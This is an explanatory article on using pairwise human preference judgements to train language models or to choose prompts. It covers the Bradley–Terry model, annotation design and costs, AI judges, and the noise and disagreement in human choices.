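# Learning from human pairwise feedback on language model outputs: training weights compared with searching for prompts

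## Pairwise comparisons and the two things they can change

Pairwise feedback on a language model consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Annotators may be paid for the work or may just be using the product. Developers can use these comparisons to change either the model or the instructions it receives. Preference-based training changes the model's weights so that it gives more responses like the ones people preferred. Prompt search looks for better instructions and leaves the weights unchanged. Both methods can use the same data and most of the same statistics.

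### What there is to change

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the response is complete. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different sampled responses. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) therefore defines a language model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over responses. Changing either the function or the prompt can change that distribution.

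The function depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token of text from the internet. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of data changes them again. The prompt is the text the model is given. In a chat product, it includes a system prompt, which is the operator's standing instruction for every request, followed by what the user typed.

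A patron asks a public library's chat assistant how to renew a book. Under system prompt A, which asks for short answers, the assistant replies in one sentence. Under system prompt B, which asks for step-by-step answers, it gives a numbered list that starts at the login page. The weights are the same under both prompts. Changing the weights through training could also produce the numbered list, without any instruction about steps in the prompt.

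OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares training with prompting. Annotators compared responses from plain GPT-3, from GPT-3 with a carefully chosen opening text in its prompt, and from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations and comparisons. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, which suggests that the prompt improved on plain GPT-3, but by less than training did. However, far more effort went into the training than into the search for a prompt. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good opening texts, then used the one that scored highest on a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to score single responses. The training involved about 40 contractors and a comparison dataset covering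 33,000 prompts.

People often can't choose freely between changing the weights and changing the prompt. A library that rents access to a model over the internet, for example, may be unable to change the model's weights. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) start from that situation in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*. They present their method as a counterpart to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference-based training, because it adapts the model's responses through the prompt instead of the weights.

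### Why people compare instead of scoring

Instead of comparing responses, people could score each one, say from 1 to 7. In principle, scores contain more information, since two scores give both an order and a distance, while a single comparison gives one bit. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this holds for human judges. They ran seven experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into orderings and counted the errors in both groups.

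| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
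| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" in those two rows is the share of answers on which people disagreed. Comparing did better in every row. That pattern would be unlikely if people compared two things by privately scoring both and subtracting, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people do something different when they compare. The time columns probably overstate the advantage of comparing, though, because one choice covers two items and the comparing group had fewer answers to give. The tagline task, which is the most like judging a chatbot, also has the smallest gap in error of the seven tasks.

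In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they give no figures for this. They also tested whether programs learn better from comparisons or scores, using a simulated judge with access to the true score. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

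Scores are unreliable partly because one annotator may give a 5 to a response that another would give a 7, and the same annotator may get stricter over an afternoon. A comparison cancels out these differences because the same person judges both responses at the same moment. This advantage also appeared among experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where five specialists judging paintings under matched conditions agreed with each other more when they compared the paintings than when they scored them.

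For chatbot responses specifically, the two formats give different answers surprisingly often. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores and choices for the same responses, and in 58% of 500 human comparisons the choice did not match the order of the scores. Some of this must be ties. Equal scores set against a definite choice counted as a mismatch, and annotators had given about 80% of the responses more than 4 out of 7, which does not leave much room to tell them apart. But the annotators also seem to have looked for different things: they rewarded dense responses when scoring and accurate ones when comparing. The format then carried through to evaluation. When people evaluated by choosing, a system built on choices beat the base model by 11.2 percentage points and a system built on scores beat it by 5.3. When people evaluated by scoring, the margins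 were 4 and 5. (GPT-3.5 supplied the judgements that went into both systems.)

Experiments with AI judges, language models that make the comparison in place of a person, have found both advantages and problems with pairwise comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that asking which of two responses was better gave far more reliable results than asking for a score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models gave two sets of responses average scores less than 0.4 points apart on a ten-point scale. When they had to choose, they still named winners, and often named a different one when the comparison was repeated. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that side-by-side judging also magnified small differences in tone and style. Human annotators may not behave the same way, but a forced choice always produces a winner, even when the two responses are equally good. Christiano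 and colleagues let their annotators mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, which seems a sensible precaution.

### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians and psychologists studied paired choices for decades before anyone applied them to chatbots. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the standard model for paired comparisons to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, independently rediscovered it in 1952. Researchers have since used it to study wine tasting, university rankings and animal behaviour, and the Elo rating system in chess is closely related to it.

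Machine learning researchers had already trained programs on people's comparisons, mostly on small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Their annotators compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds over each choice. One neural network learned a score that explained the choices, and a second learned to behave in ways that earned a high score. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. Other groups applied the method to text summaries in 2019 and 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general instructions in 2022. In 2024, Lin and colleagues used the same statistical model to choose prompts.

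### The Bradley–Terry model

The model starts from a number nobody can observe. Each option has a utility, written u, and people tend to pick the option with the higher utility, though not every time. The chance that someone prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(u(a) - u(b))))

With equal utilities the chance is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Suppose that in the library's case prompt B has a utility 0.4 higher than prompt A. Then B's win rate against A, the share of comparisons it wins, is 1 / (1 + exp(-0.4)), or about 60%.

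The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and analysts fix it by convention, often by making the utilities sum to zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the responses their annotators had written averaged zero. Patrons might find both assistants useless and still lean towards B, so a utility 0.4 above A's does not mean that B is good.

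One justification for this curve assumes that each option's utility gets a random disturbance at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the larger total. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, this gives the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model. If they follow the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution, it gives Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. They also give a derivation from odds, which multiply along a chain under Bradley–Terry. B's odds against A are exp(0.4), about 1.49 to 1. If a third prompt C has a utility 0.3 above B's, its odds against B are about 1.35 to 1, so its odds against A must be 1.49 × 1.35, about 2 to 1. C's predicted win rate against A is therefore 67%, even though no patron has compared the two.

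In practice the utilities are unknown and the analyst works backwards from the choices. The usual method is maximum likelihood: find the utilities under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. Say the library collects 100 comparisons and B wins 60. Write d for u(B) - u(A), and p for the chance that B wins, which depends on d through the formula. The logarithm of the probability of the data is

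L(d) = 60 log(p) + 40 log(1 - p)

The slope of L with respect to d is 60 - 100p. It is zero when p = 0.6, so the best estimate is d = log(60/40), about 0.405. If the two utilities must sum to zero, A's is -0.2 and B's is 0.2.

With more than two options, L is the sum of one such expression for every pair. There is generally no closed-form solution, but L has no local maxima besides the global one, so a computer can find the maximum easily. At the maximum, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

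The method doesn't always give a finite estimate. For example, if B wins all of its first ten comparisons, L keeps rising as d grows. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Lester Ford's 1957 proof that a finite and unique estimate exists if and only if, however the options are split into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. The common remedy is a small penalty on large utilities, and Lin and colleagues put a similar penalty on the network they use to estimate utilities.

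A deeper limit of Bradley–Terry is that it gives each option one number, which forces a consistent ranking. Ten prompts have 45 pairwise win rates, and the model has to reproduce them all from nine free numbers. If patrons prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of utilities can fit those preferences.

### How much better, and why

The fitted difference of 0.4 measures how reliably people pick B, not how much better B is. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two corrections, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements about the same value. In the library, prompt B might win two requests out of three on layout and lose the third because it gave a patron the wrong return date. B has more wins, but the librarian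 might well not prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no training method given only which response won can always find the model its developer would most prefer. Repeating each comparison many times would not distinguish the spelling correction from the medical one, and real datasets mostly contain just one comparison per pair of responses.

Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better response in place of the worse one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model fitted to the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one fitted to plain choices. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the test used the same kind of answer that the first model had trained on, and no money changed hands. Still, the method adds little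 time. A graded choice is less demanding. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants could call a response "much better" or "slightly better" and add a note explaining why, which captures some of the reason for a preference as well as its strength. The experimenters tested models only on the "much better" judgements because the "slightly better" ones were far less repeatable. This leaves open whether choices reflect stable preferences at all.

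### One set of choices, two uses

Training and prompt search assign utility to different things. In training, the utility belongs to a response to a particular request. Fang and colleagues describe the usual set-up, in which a single function computes the utility from the text of the request and the response, so that it also covers responses nobody has compared. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the choices directly. In prompt search, the utility belongs to the prompt, although the annotator sees only responses. A 60% win rate for prompt B therefore combines the effects of luck in the sampled responses, differences between requests, and differences between patrons. Finding the best option from paired choices alone is called the dueling bandit problem, and Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from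 Human Preferences* list diets and video recommendations among its applications.

The library now has 100 requests, each with two responses and a patron's choice. Preference-based training would use this data to adjust the model's weights so that responses like the chosen ones become more probable, which here would mostly mean more step-by-step answers. Prompt search would use it to estimate which system prompt produces the responses patrons choose more often. The library would then switch to prompt B and leave the weights unchanged.

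## Collecting comparisons: who judges, what they see and what it costs

The sources of the library's requests, responses and judges affect what the 60% win rate means and whether the same data will be useful for training.

### Requests and responses

The safest source of requests is what people have already asked. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons for which NVIDIA took requests from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. NVIDIA sampled some requests by language and others by topic and difficulty. Annotators then skipped any that contained personal data, asked for medical or legal advice, or needed something the models couldn't do, such as opening a web page. The library would likewise have to remove patrons' names and card numbers. Every exclusion narrows what the result covers. If the library drops questions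 about unpaid fines because they come close to legal advice, it won't learn how its two prompts handle them.

There are several ways to get the two responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) sampled one small model twice with the same prompt. Wang and colleagues drew on 17 models and gave each request to two of them. Prompt search has to run one model with two system prompts, as the library does, because you can't tell which prompt is better from two samples of the same one.

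The requirement is looser for training, but the source of the responses still matters. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert advises collecting comparisons on responses from the model the developer is about to train, or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. He adds that the evidence for this is not well documented. The library follows this advice if it trains the model that wrote the responses. If a request comes in the middle of a conversation, annotators usually read the whole exchange and judge only the last response.

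### Instructions, ties and order

NVIDIA's annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on five scales, including correctness and clarity, then chose between the two and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine but no AI tools. Programmers had to check that code contained enough comments, and annotators working in other languages had to mark down responses in the wrong language. Instructions like these partly define what "better" means. If the library tells its judges to value completeness, prompt B will probably win more often.

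Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much the judges' instructions and tools matter. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. Adding a description of the task and of what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and also letting annotators use search engines and AI assistants raised it to 74.2. Most of the gain came from being able to check things. It would probably be smaller where the choice is a matter of taste, because the benchmarks include many questions with a correct answer.

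Asking annotators for reasons adds little time. CH-Wang and colleagues gave annotators long responses to deliberately difficult requests. Annotators who only chose the better response took 419 seconds on average, and those who also marked the passages they liked and disliked, and said why, took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite made a new training pair, so one session produced about ten pairs instead of one. On a chess-style rating scale based on human judgments, training on plain choices raised the model from 1383 to 1465, and training on the rewrites raised it to 1634. The test used only 40 requests, and the 95% interval for the gap between the two methods ran from 4 to 247 points.

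Designers also have to decide whether judges may call a tie. NVIDIA's six-step scale ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". It had no option for a tie, but judges could separately mark that neither response was valid. Lambert describes a common five-step scale that allows ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the judgements in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, were ties, and it left them out of both training and testing. The library has good reason to keep them. If 26% of its patrons saw no difference and B won 60% of the remaining choices, then 44% of all patrons preferred B, 30% preferred A and 26% saw no difference, which is a weaker case for switching than "60%" suggests.

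Degrees of preference are harder to compare between groups of annotators. NVIDIA's annotators came from two companies. Those from Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while those from Translated, who handled the languages other than English, clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues think the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the requests in other languages may have been easier. Lambert notes that developers often reduce the degrees to a win or loss before training anyway.

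The order of the responses needs to be randomized. Suppose patrons pick the left-hand response 55% of the time when the two are equally good. If prompt B's response always appears on the left, B will win 55% of comparisons even when its responses are no better. Flipping a coin to set the order of each comparison removes this advantage on average, as long as the software records which prompt produced which response and hides that from the judge. Wang and colleagues checked whether their judges favoured one position by averaging all the judgements on a scale from -3 to 3. The average was -0.003 overall and -0.128 for code. The code average shows a slight lean towards the first response, which could also have arisen because stronger models appeared first more often.

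### Paid annotators

Published prices for human judgements range from 8 cents to more than $10, mostly because the tasks differ. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, £9 an hour to label short TikTok comments, which came to 8.3 cents per comment. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd workers marked passages in model-written texts, which took about 129 seconds and cost about 50 cents per text. Neither task involved comparing two responses. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) showed annotators two responses side by side and paid them about $18 an hour. At that rate, the seven-minute choices that CH-Wang and colleagues timed would cost $2.10 each.

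*Balancing the Budget* (2025) relies on a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human label of any kind. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) gives a higher range for a human preference as of 2026, from about $1 to sometimes more than $10. The increase may have more to do with harder requests and longer responses than with wages.

Unreliable annotators can double the cost of usable data. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers identifying whom the word "they" referred to cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only the reliable workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students, recruited more carefully, cost $68.75.

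Crowd workers are fast, at least on simple tasks. They finished each labelling study in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. Large commercial orders are slower. Lambert describes weekly deliveries over six weeks even for a contract of about $500,000, which he counts as small. Buyers often throw out much of the early batches while they and the supplier are still settling the requirements. They also have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

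Specialists are worth the money when other people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for programming. But neither specialists nor crowd workers are necessarily typical of the people who will use the product. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries judged NVIDIA's responses. About 57% of those who worked on general requests were in the United States, while the programmers were mostly in the United States, India and Egypt. A paid annotator who judges the library's responses has to guess what a patron would want. The annotator may do well at spotting a wrong return date, but less well at deciding how much detail a patron has the patience to read.

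### Users shown two answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. This costs the operator little more than generating the second response, and the judge is the person who asked the question. But users have no particular reason to judge carefully, and the operator can't add test questions with known answers, because users write the requests. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to spot careless users without knowing the right answer to any request.

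They take the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than not, while users who click at random will choose it half the time. Write μ for the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η for a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

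P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ - 1/2)

If μ is 0.74, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 should choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 about 27 times. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness (η) with an expectation–maximization algorithm, which alternates between inferring each user's η and re-estimating how η varies across users. They then remove the least attentive users and train on the remaining users' choices.

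The test used 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. The attentive choices came from a reward model and the careless ones from a random draw. After DPO training on all the choices, the model's win rate against its original version was 58% to 67% across four settings. Filtering the data to keep only the most attentive 80% of users added 1 to 6 percentage points. The filter added nothing when both responses came from the same model. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so the experiment shows that the filter works if real users behave that way, which is still an open question.

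The library would have two problems with this method. First, the library's prompts are close in quality, with a μ of about 0.6, so an attentive patron would choose B about 30 times in 50 and a careless one about 26 times. Luck alone can easily produce that gap, and few patrons will make 50 comparisons. Second, the formula treats unusual tastes as carelessness. A patron who reads closely but prefers short answers about half the time looks the same as one who clicks at random, so the filter would remove both. Cai and Li suggest sorting users into groups first. This would help if the library knew which groups to look for.

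Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a request should judge the responses, a question he credits to the AI researcher John Schulman. People may prefer the response that agrees with them. This hardly matters for a question about renewing a book, but a patron who asks whether a fine is fair may well pick the more sympathetic answer over the more accurate one.

### AI judges

An AI judge costs a small fraction of what people do. *LLMs as Span Annotators* reports a cost of $3.60 per thousand texts for OpenAI's o3-mini, against about $500 for crowd workers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labels from GPT-5.2 cost 0.1 cents each, against 8.3 cents for labels from people. The most expensive models save much less. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro costs about $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens for each, against a total of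 £0.41 for labels from three crowd workers. AI judges are also available at any hour, and most answer within seconds.

AI judges agree with people often, but far from always. Liu and colleagues compared AI judges with human choices that they had kept out of training. GPT-4o agreed with 74.3% of these choices and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 72.1%, where guessing would give 50%. A much smaller reward model, trained on comparisons that people had helped to check, agreed with 81.2%. Both AI judges date from 2024, and later models are much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is objectively right, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, scored 86.2%.

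A judge that is more accurate on facts isn't necessarily better at judging what a particular person wants. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three people and several AI judges rated responses tailored to individual users. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average rating of 4.0, compared with 3.2 from people, and the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.38 (1 would mean the same order). AI judges also considered 40–60% of the stored facts about a user relevant to a request, compared with about 20% for people.

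Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, and that AI preferences are the reverse. More data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias. Prompt B's responses are longer, so if an AI judge favors long responses more than patrons do, B will win too often, even with 30,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues mention that GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. The library could check for problems like these by having patrons judge a sample of the same pairs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, academic experiments often get similar results from training on AI and human preferences, but leading AI companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

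### Using people to guide AI judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the most detailed account of mixing the two. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs published by other groups, nearly all containing model-written text, and set out to correct the labels. In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, checked a portion of the pairs to produce what the team called gold labels. The annotators could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

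AI judges then labelled many more pairs. For each pair, the judge's prompt included up to eight similar pairs with their gold labels, as examples of how people had decided. The team combined the verdicts of several models, trained a reward model on them and tested it against the gold labels. Wherever the reward model was wrong, they fetched eight similar pairs for the AI judges to label next. Where it was right, they fetched fewer the more confident it was, with four if it had given the correct response a 60% chance of winning and one if it had given a 90% chance. They went through this cycle eight times.

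The second stage used no human labour. It used reward models from the first stage, with help from the AI judges, to identify which of the remaining labels were reliable. The final training set had 26 million pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept and with 92% of those it had reversed.

To compare ways of labelling, the team relabelled the gold pairs by four methods and counted how often each matched the original label.

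| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

People working alone did better than AI judges working alone, but worse than AI judges with human guidance. The size of the second gap is uncertain, because the gold labels came from people who were allowed to use AI tools, which puts people without such tools at a disadvantage. The examples in the AI judges' prompts also came from those labels, so the judges could pick up that team's habits. Before they had the examples, AI judges with human curation were only one point ahead of people on subjective pairs, which are closest to the library's choice between short and step-by-step answers.

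Results on outside benchmarks give firmer support for keeping people involved. After eight rounds, the average score of a reward model trained with human guidance rose from 73.0 to 83.0, while that of one trained with the same kind of filtering but no human guidance rose from 70.5 to 74.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may miss the preferences of minorities, because annotators followed written criteria for each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide.

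Human labelling was slow. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Some researchers labelled without pay, so another team might spend more.

### The library's bill

The library might want 300 comparisons to choose between two prompts. Training could take far more. A reasonable figure is 30,000, which is close to the number of prompts in InstructGPT's comparison dataset. The estimates below assume that a crowd worker needs two minutes per comparison and earns $18 an hour. The second row adds the proportion of waste found in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*. The estimates exclude website fees.

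| Who judges | Price per comparison | 300 comparisons | 30,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $0.60 | $180 | $18,000 |
| Crowd workers, counting only usable answers | $1.37 | $410 | $41,000 |
| Human preferences at Lambert's 2026 prices | $1–$10 | $300–$3,000 | $30,000–$300,000 |
| Inexpensive AI judge | $0.01 | $3 | $300 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro as judge | $0.36 | $108 | $10,800 |

These prices are for one judgement per pair. Wang and colleagues collected three to five, which would make the cost three to five times as high. Judging 300 comparisons takes 10 hours, and judging 30,000 takes 1,000 hours, or a full working week for 25 people.

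Patrons would judge for free, but the library would have to wait for their comparisons. If its assistant gets 200 requests a day, shows two responses for one request in ten, and half of those patrons choose one, the library collects 10 comparisons a day, or 300 in a month and 30,000 in about eight years. For choosing a prompt, then, patrons are the cheapest judges and also the ones whose opinions matter. To train on 30,000 comparisons, the library would have to pay crowd workers, use an AI judge, or combine them as Liu and colleagues did. It would spend about $2,050 if it bought 1,000 comparisons from crowd workers at $0.60 each and used them to guide an AI judge, which would make the other 29,000 at the $0.05 each that Liu and colleagues assume. It is uncertain whether 1,000 human labels would be enough. Liu and colleagues suggest around 100,000 for a general-purpose reward model, but a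 library assistant has a much narrower job.

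## How noisy the judgements are and how many are needed

B won 60 of the library's 100 comparisons and A won 40. Some of the patrons who chose A may have misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Some may have a bias, such as picking the longer answer whatever it contains. Some may really want short answers. Others may have had no preference but had to choose. The 60 choices for B could have any of the same causes.

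Collecting more choices reduces the effect of slips and random clicks, but it does not correct a shared bias, whether the judges are people or AI models. When people really prefer different outputs, their disagreement is not an error that more choices could remove.

### Four ways to get 60%

Each row below describes an imaginary group of patrons that would choose B in 60% of comparisons. The other columns show how often two choices would match if one patron judged the same pair of responses twice, having forgotten the first time, or if two patrons each judged it once.

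| What lies behind the 60% | Same patron, asked twice | Two patrons |
|---|---|---|
| Slips: B's response is better for two requests in three, everyone can see it, and 20% of clicks go wrong | 68% | 68% |
| Bias: everyone picks the longer response, and B's is longer for 60% of requests | 100% | 100% |
| Disagreement: 60% of patrons always want B's response and 40% always want A's | 100% | 52% |
| No preference: 20% of patrons always want B's response and the rest pick at random | 60% | 52% |

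Slips lower both how often patrons match their own earlier choices and how often they match each other, because a misclick is as likely to contradict one as the other. Disagreement lowers only the match between patrons. Patrons with no preference don't reliably match anyone, including themselves. Shared bias is the hardest to spot, because everyone agrees. Real data mix all four, so the library would need both figures and a separate check for bias.

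A single round of choices can't distinguish weak preferences from inattentive users. Cai and Li point out that a 60% win rate could come from fully attentive users who choose the stronger model 60% of the time, or from users with an attentiveness of 0.2 who would always choose it if they read carefully. Their method needs outside information to distinguish the two, such as a few dozen expert comparisons.

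### Position, length and tone

Showing a pair again in the opposite order helps distinguish a preference for one response from a habit of picking one side. Someone who favours the left side of the screen will pick the left response both times, even though the responses have swapped places. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, the judges assessing overall quality picked whichever response came first in 16.4% of comparisons and whichever came second in 5.4%. People seem less prone to this. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken dialogues with AI systems, measured almost no position bias in human judges (-1.76%) but a clear bias towards longer responses (12.9%, against 17.3% for AI judges).

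Swapping the order doesn't reveal length bias, because the longer response stays longer. The library could check whether B still wins on requests where the two responses are about the same length. Even then, it's hard to say how much of a preference for length is bias, since a longer answer may contain the step a patron needed. Annotators working in Hindi for *PRIMEAPE* preferred the longer response 85.6% of the time when judging relevance, which could reflect bias or more useful content. When people called two responses a tie but an AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, which looks more like bias.

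A cleaner test is to rewrite a response so that only one feature changes. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* cites earlier evidence that language models favour assertive responses. To find out whether patrons do too, the library could show them the same answer in hesitant and confident wording. The test should include some wrong answers, because a confident tone does the most harm when the answer is wrong.

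### How often people agree

Agreement rates reported in 2026 vary a lot with the task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) asked which of two research proposals was better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowd workers compare short chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset and checked their choices against the original labels. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices.

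| Source | Whose choices | Same choice | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Two experts | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two annotators | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Several annotators | – | 0.24 |
| Wu | A crowd worker and the original label | 56.1% | – |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days apart | 68.0% | – |

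The last column uses related statistics (kappa and alpha) that account for chance agreement, since two people who choose by flipping coins agree half the time. On both, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time with the annotators of the dataset that Wu used, so low agreement on those pairs is not new.

Even experts agree more on some subjects than on others. Their agreement on the research reports was 0.50 beyond chance for law and 0.48 for science, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The library's choice between short and step-by-step answers is probably closer to daily life than to law.

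A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the experts' 71.4% agreement doesn't set a practical upper limit for models trained on their labels, although the same study treats it as one. For example, if each expert independently gets 17% of pairs wrong, two experts will agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always picks the better report will agree with each expert 83% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the majority of annotators 72% of the time, although two annotators matched each other only 56% of the time.

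How often people repeat their own choices is more useful for estimating random errors. If people flip their choice at random with probability e each time, two choices on the same pair match with probability (1 - e)² + e². *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a 68% match rate, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. People repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, which correspond to flip rates of about 15% and 29%.

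These figures are rough because they come from 75 repeats. The 95% interval for the overall flip rate is roughly 12% to 31%. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change, so outright reversals may have been rarer. The random flips include choices people made without any preference, which look the same as slips in this data.

To separate disagreement from slips, researchers need to measure how well people agree with each other and with themselves on the same task. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a good design for this, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were instead of choosing between them. They rated some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order, and every repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. Different people's ratings of overall similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.47.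 People seem to have applied their own standards fairly steadily, though "within one point" is a lenient test on such a short scale. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses to identify annotators who weren't reading.

Noisy individual choices can still add up to a stable result. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot responses that placed advertisements in different ways. When the researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, the two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. Agreement was low in *What Proves You Wrong*, but the ranking of models stayed the same when the researchers removed any one annotator. This stability rules out luck, but not a bias shared by all the annotators, which would produce equally stable results.

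### Disagreement that isn't error

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty people in Malaysia to mark every response they found acceptable instead of choosing one. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three people. In one of their examples, the year of Malaysia's independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one acceptable response.

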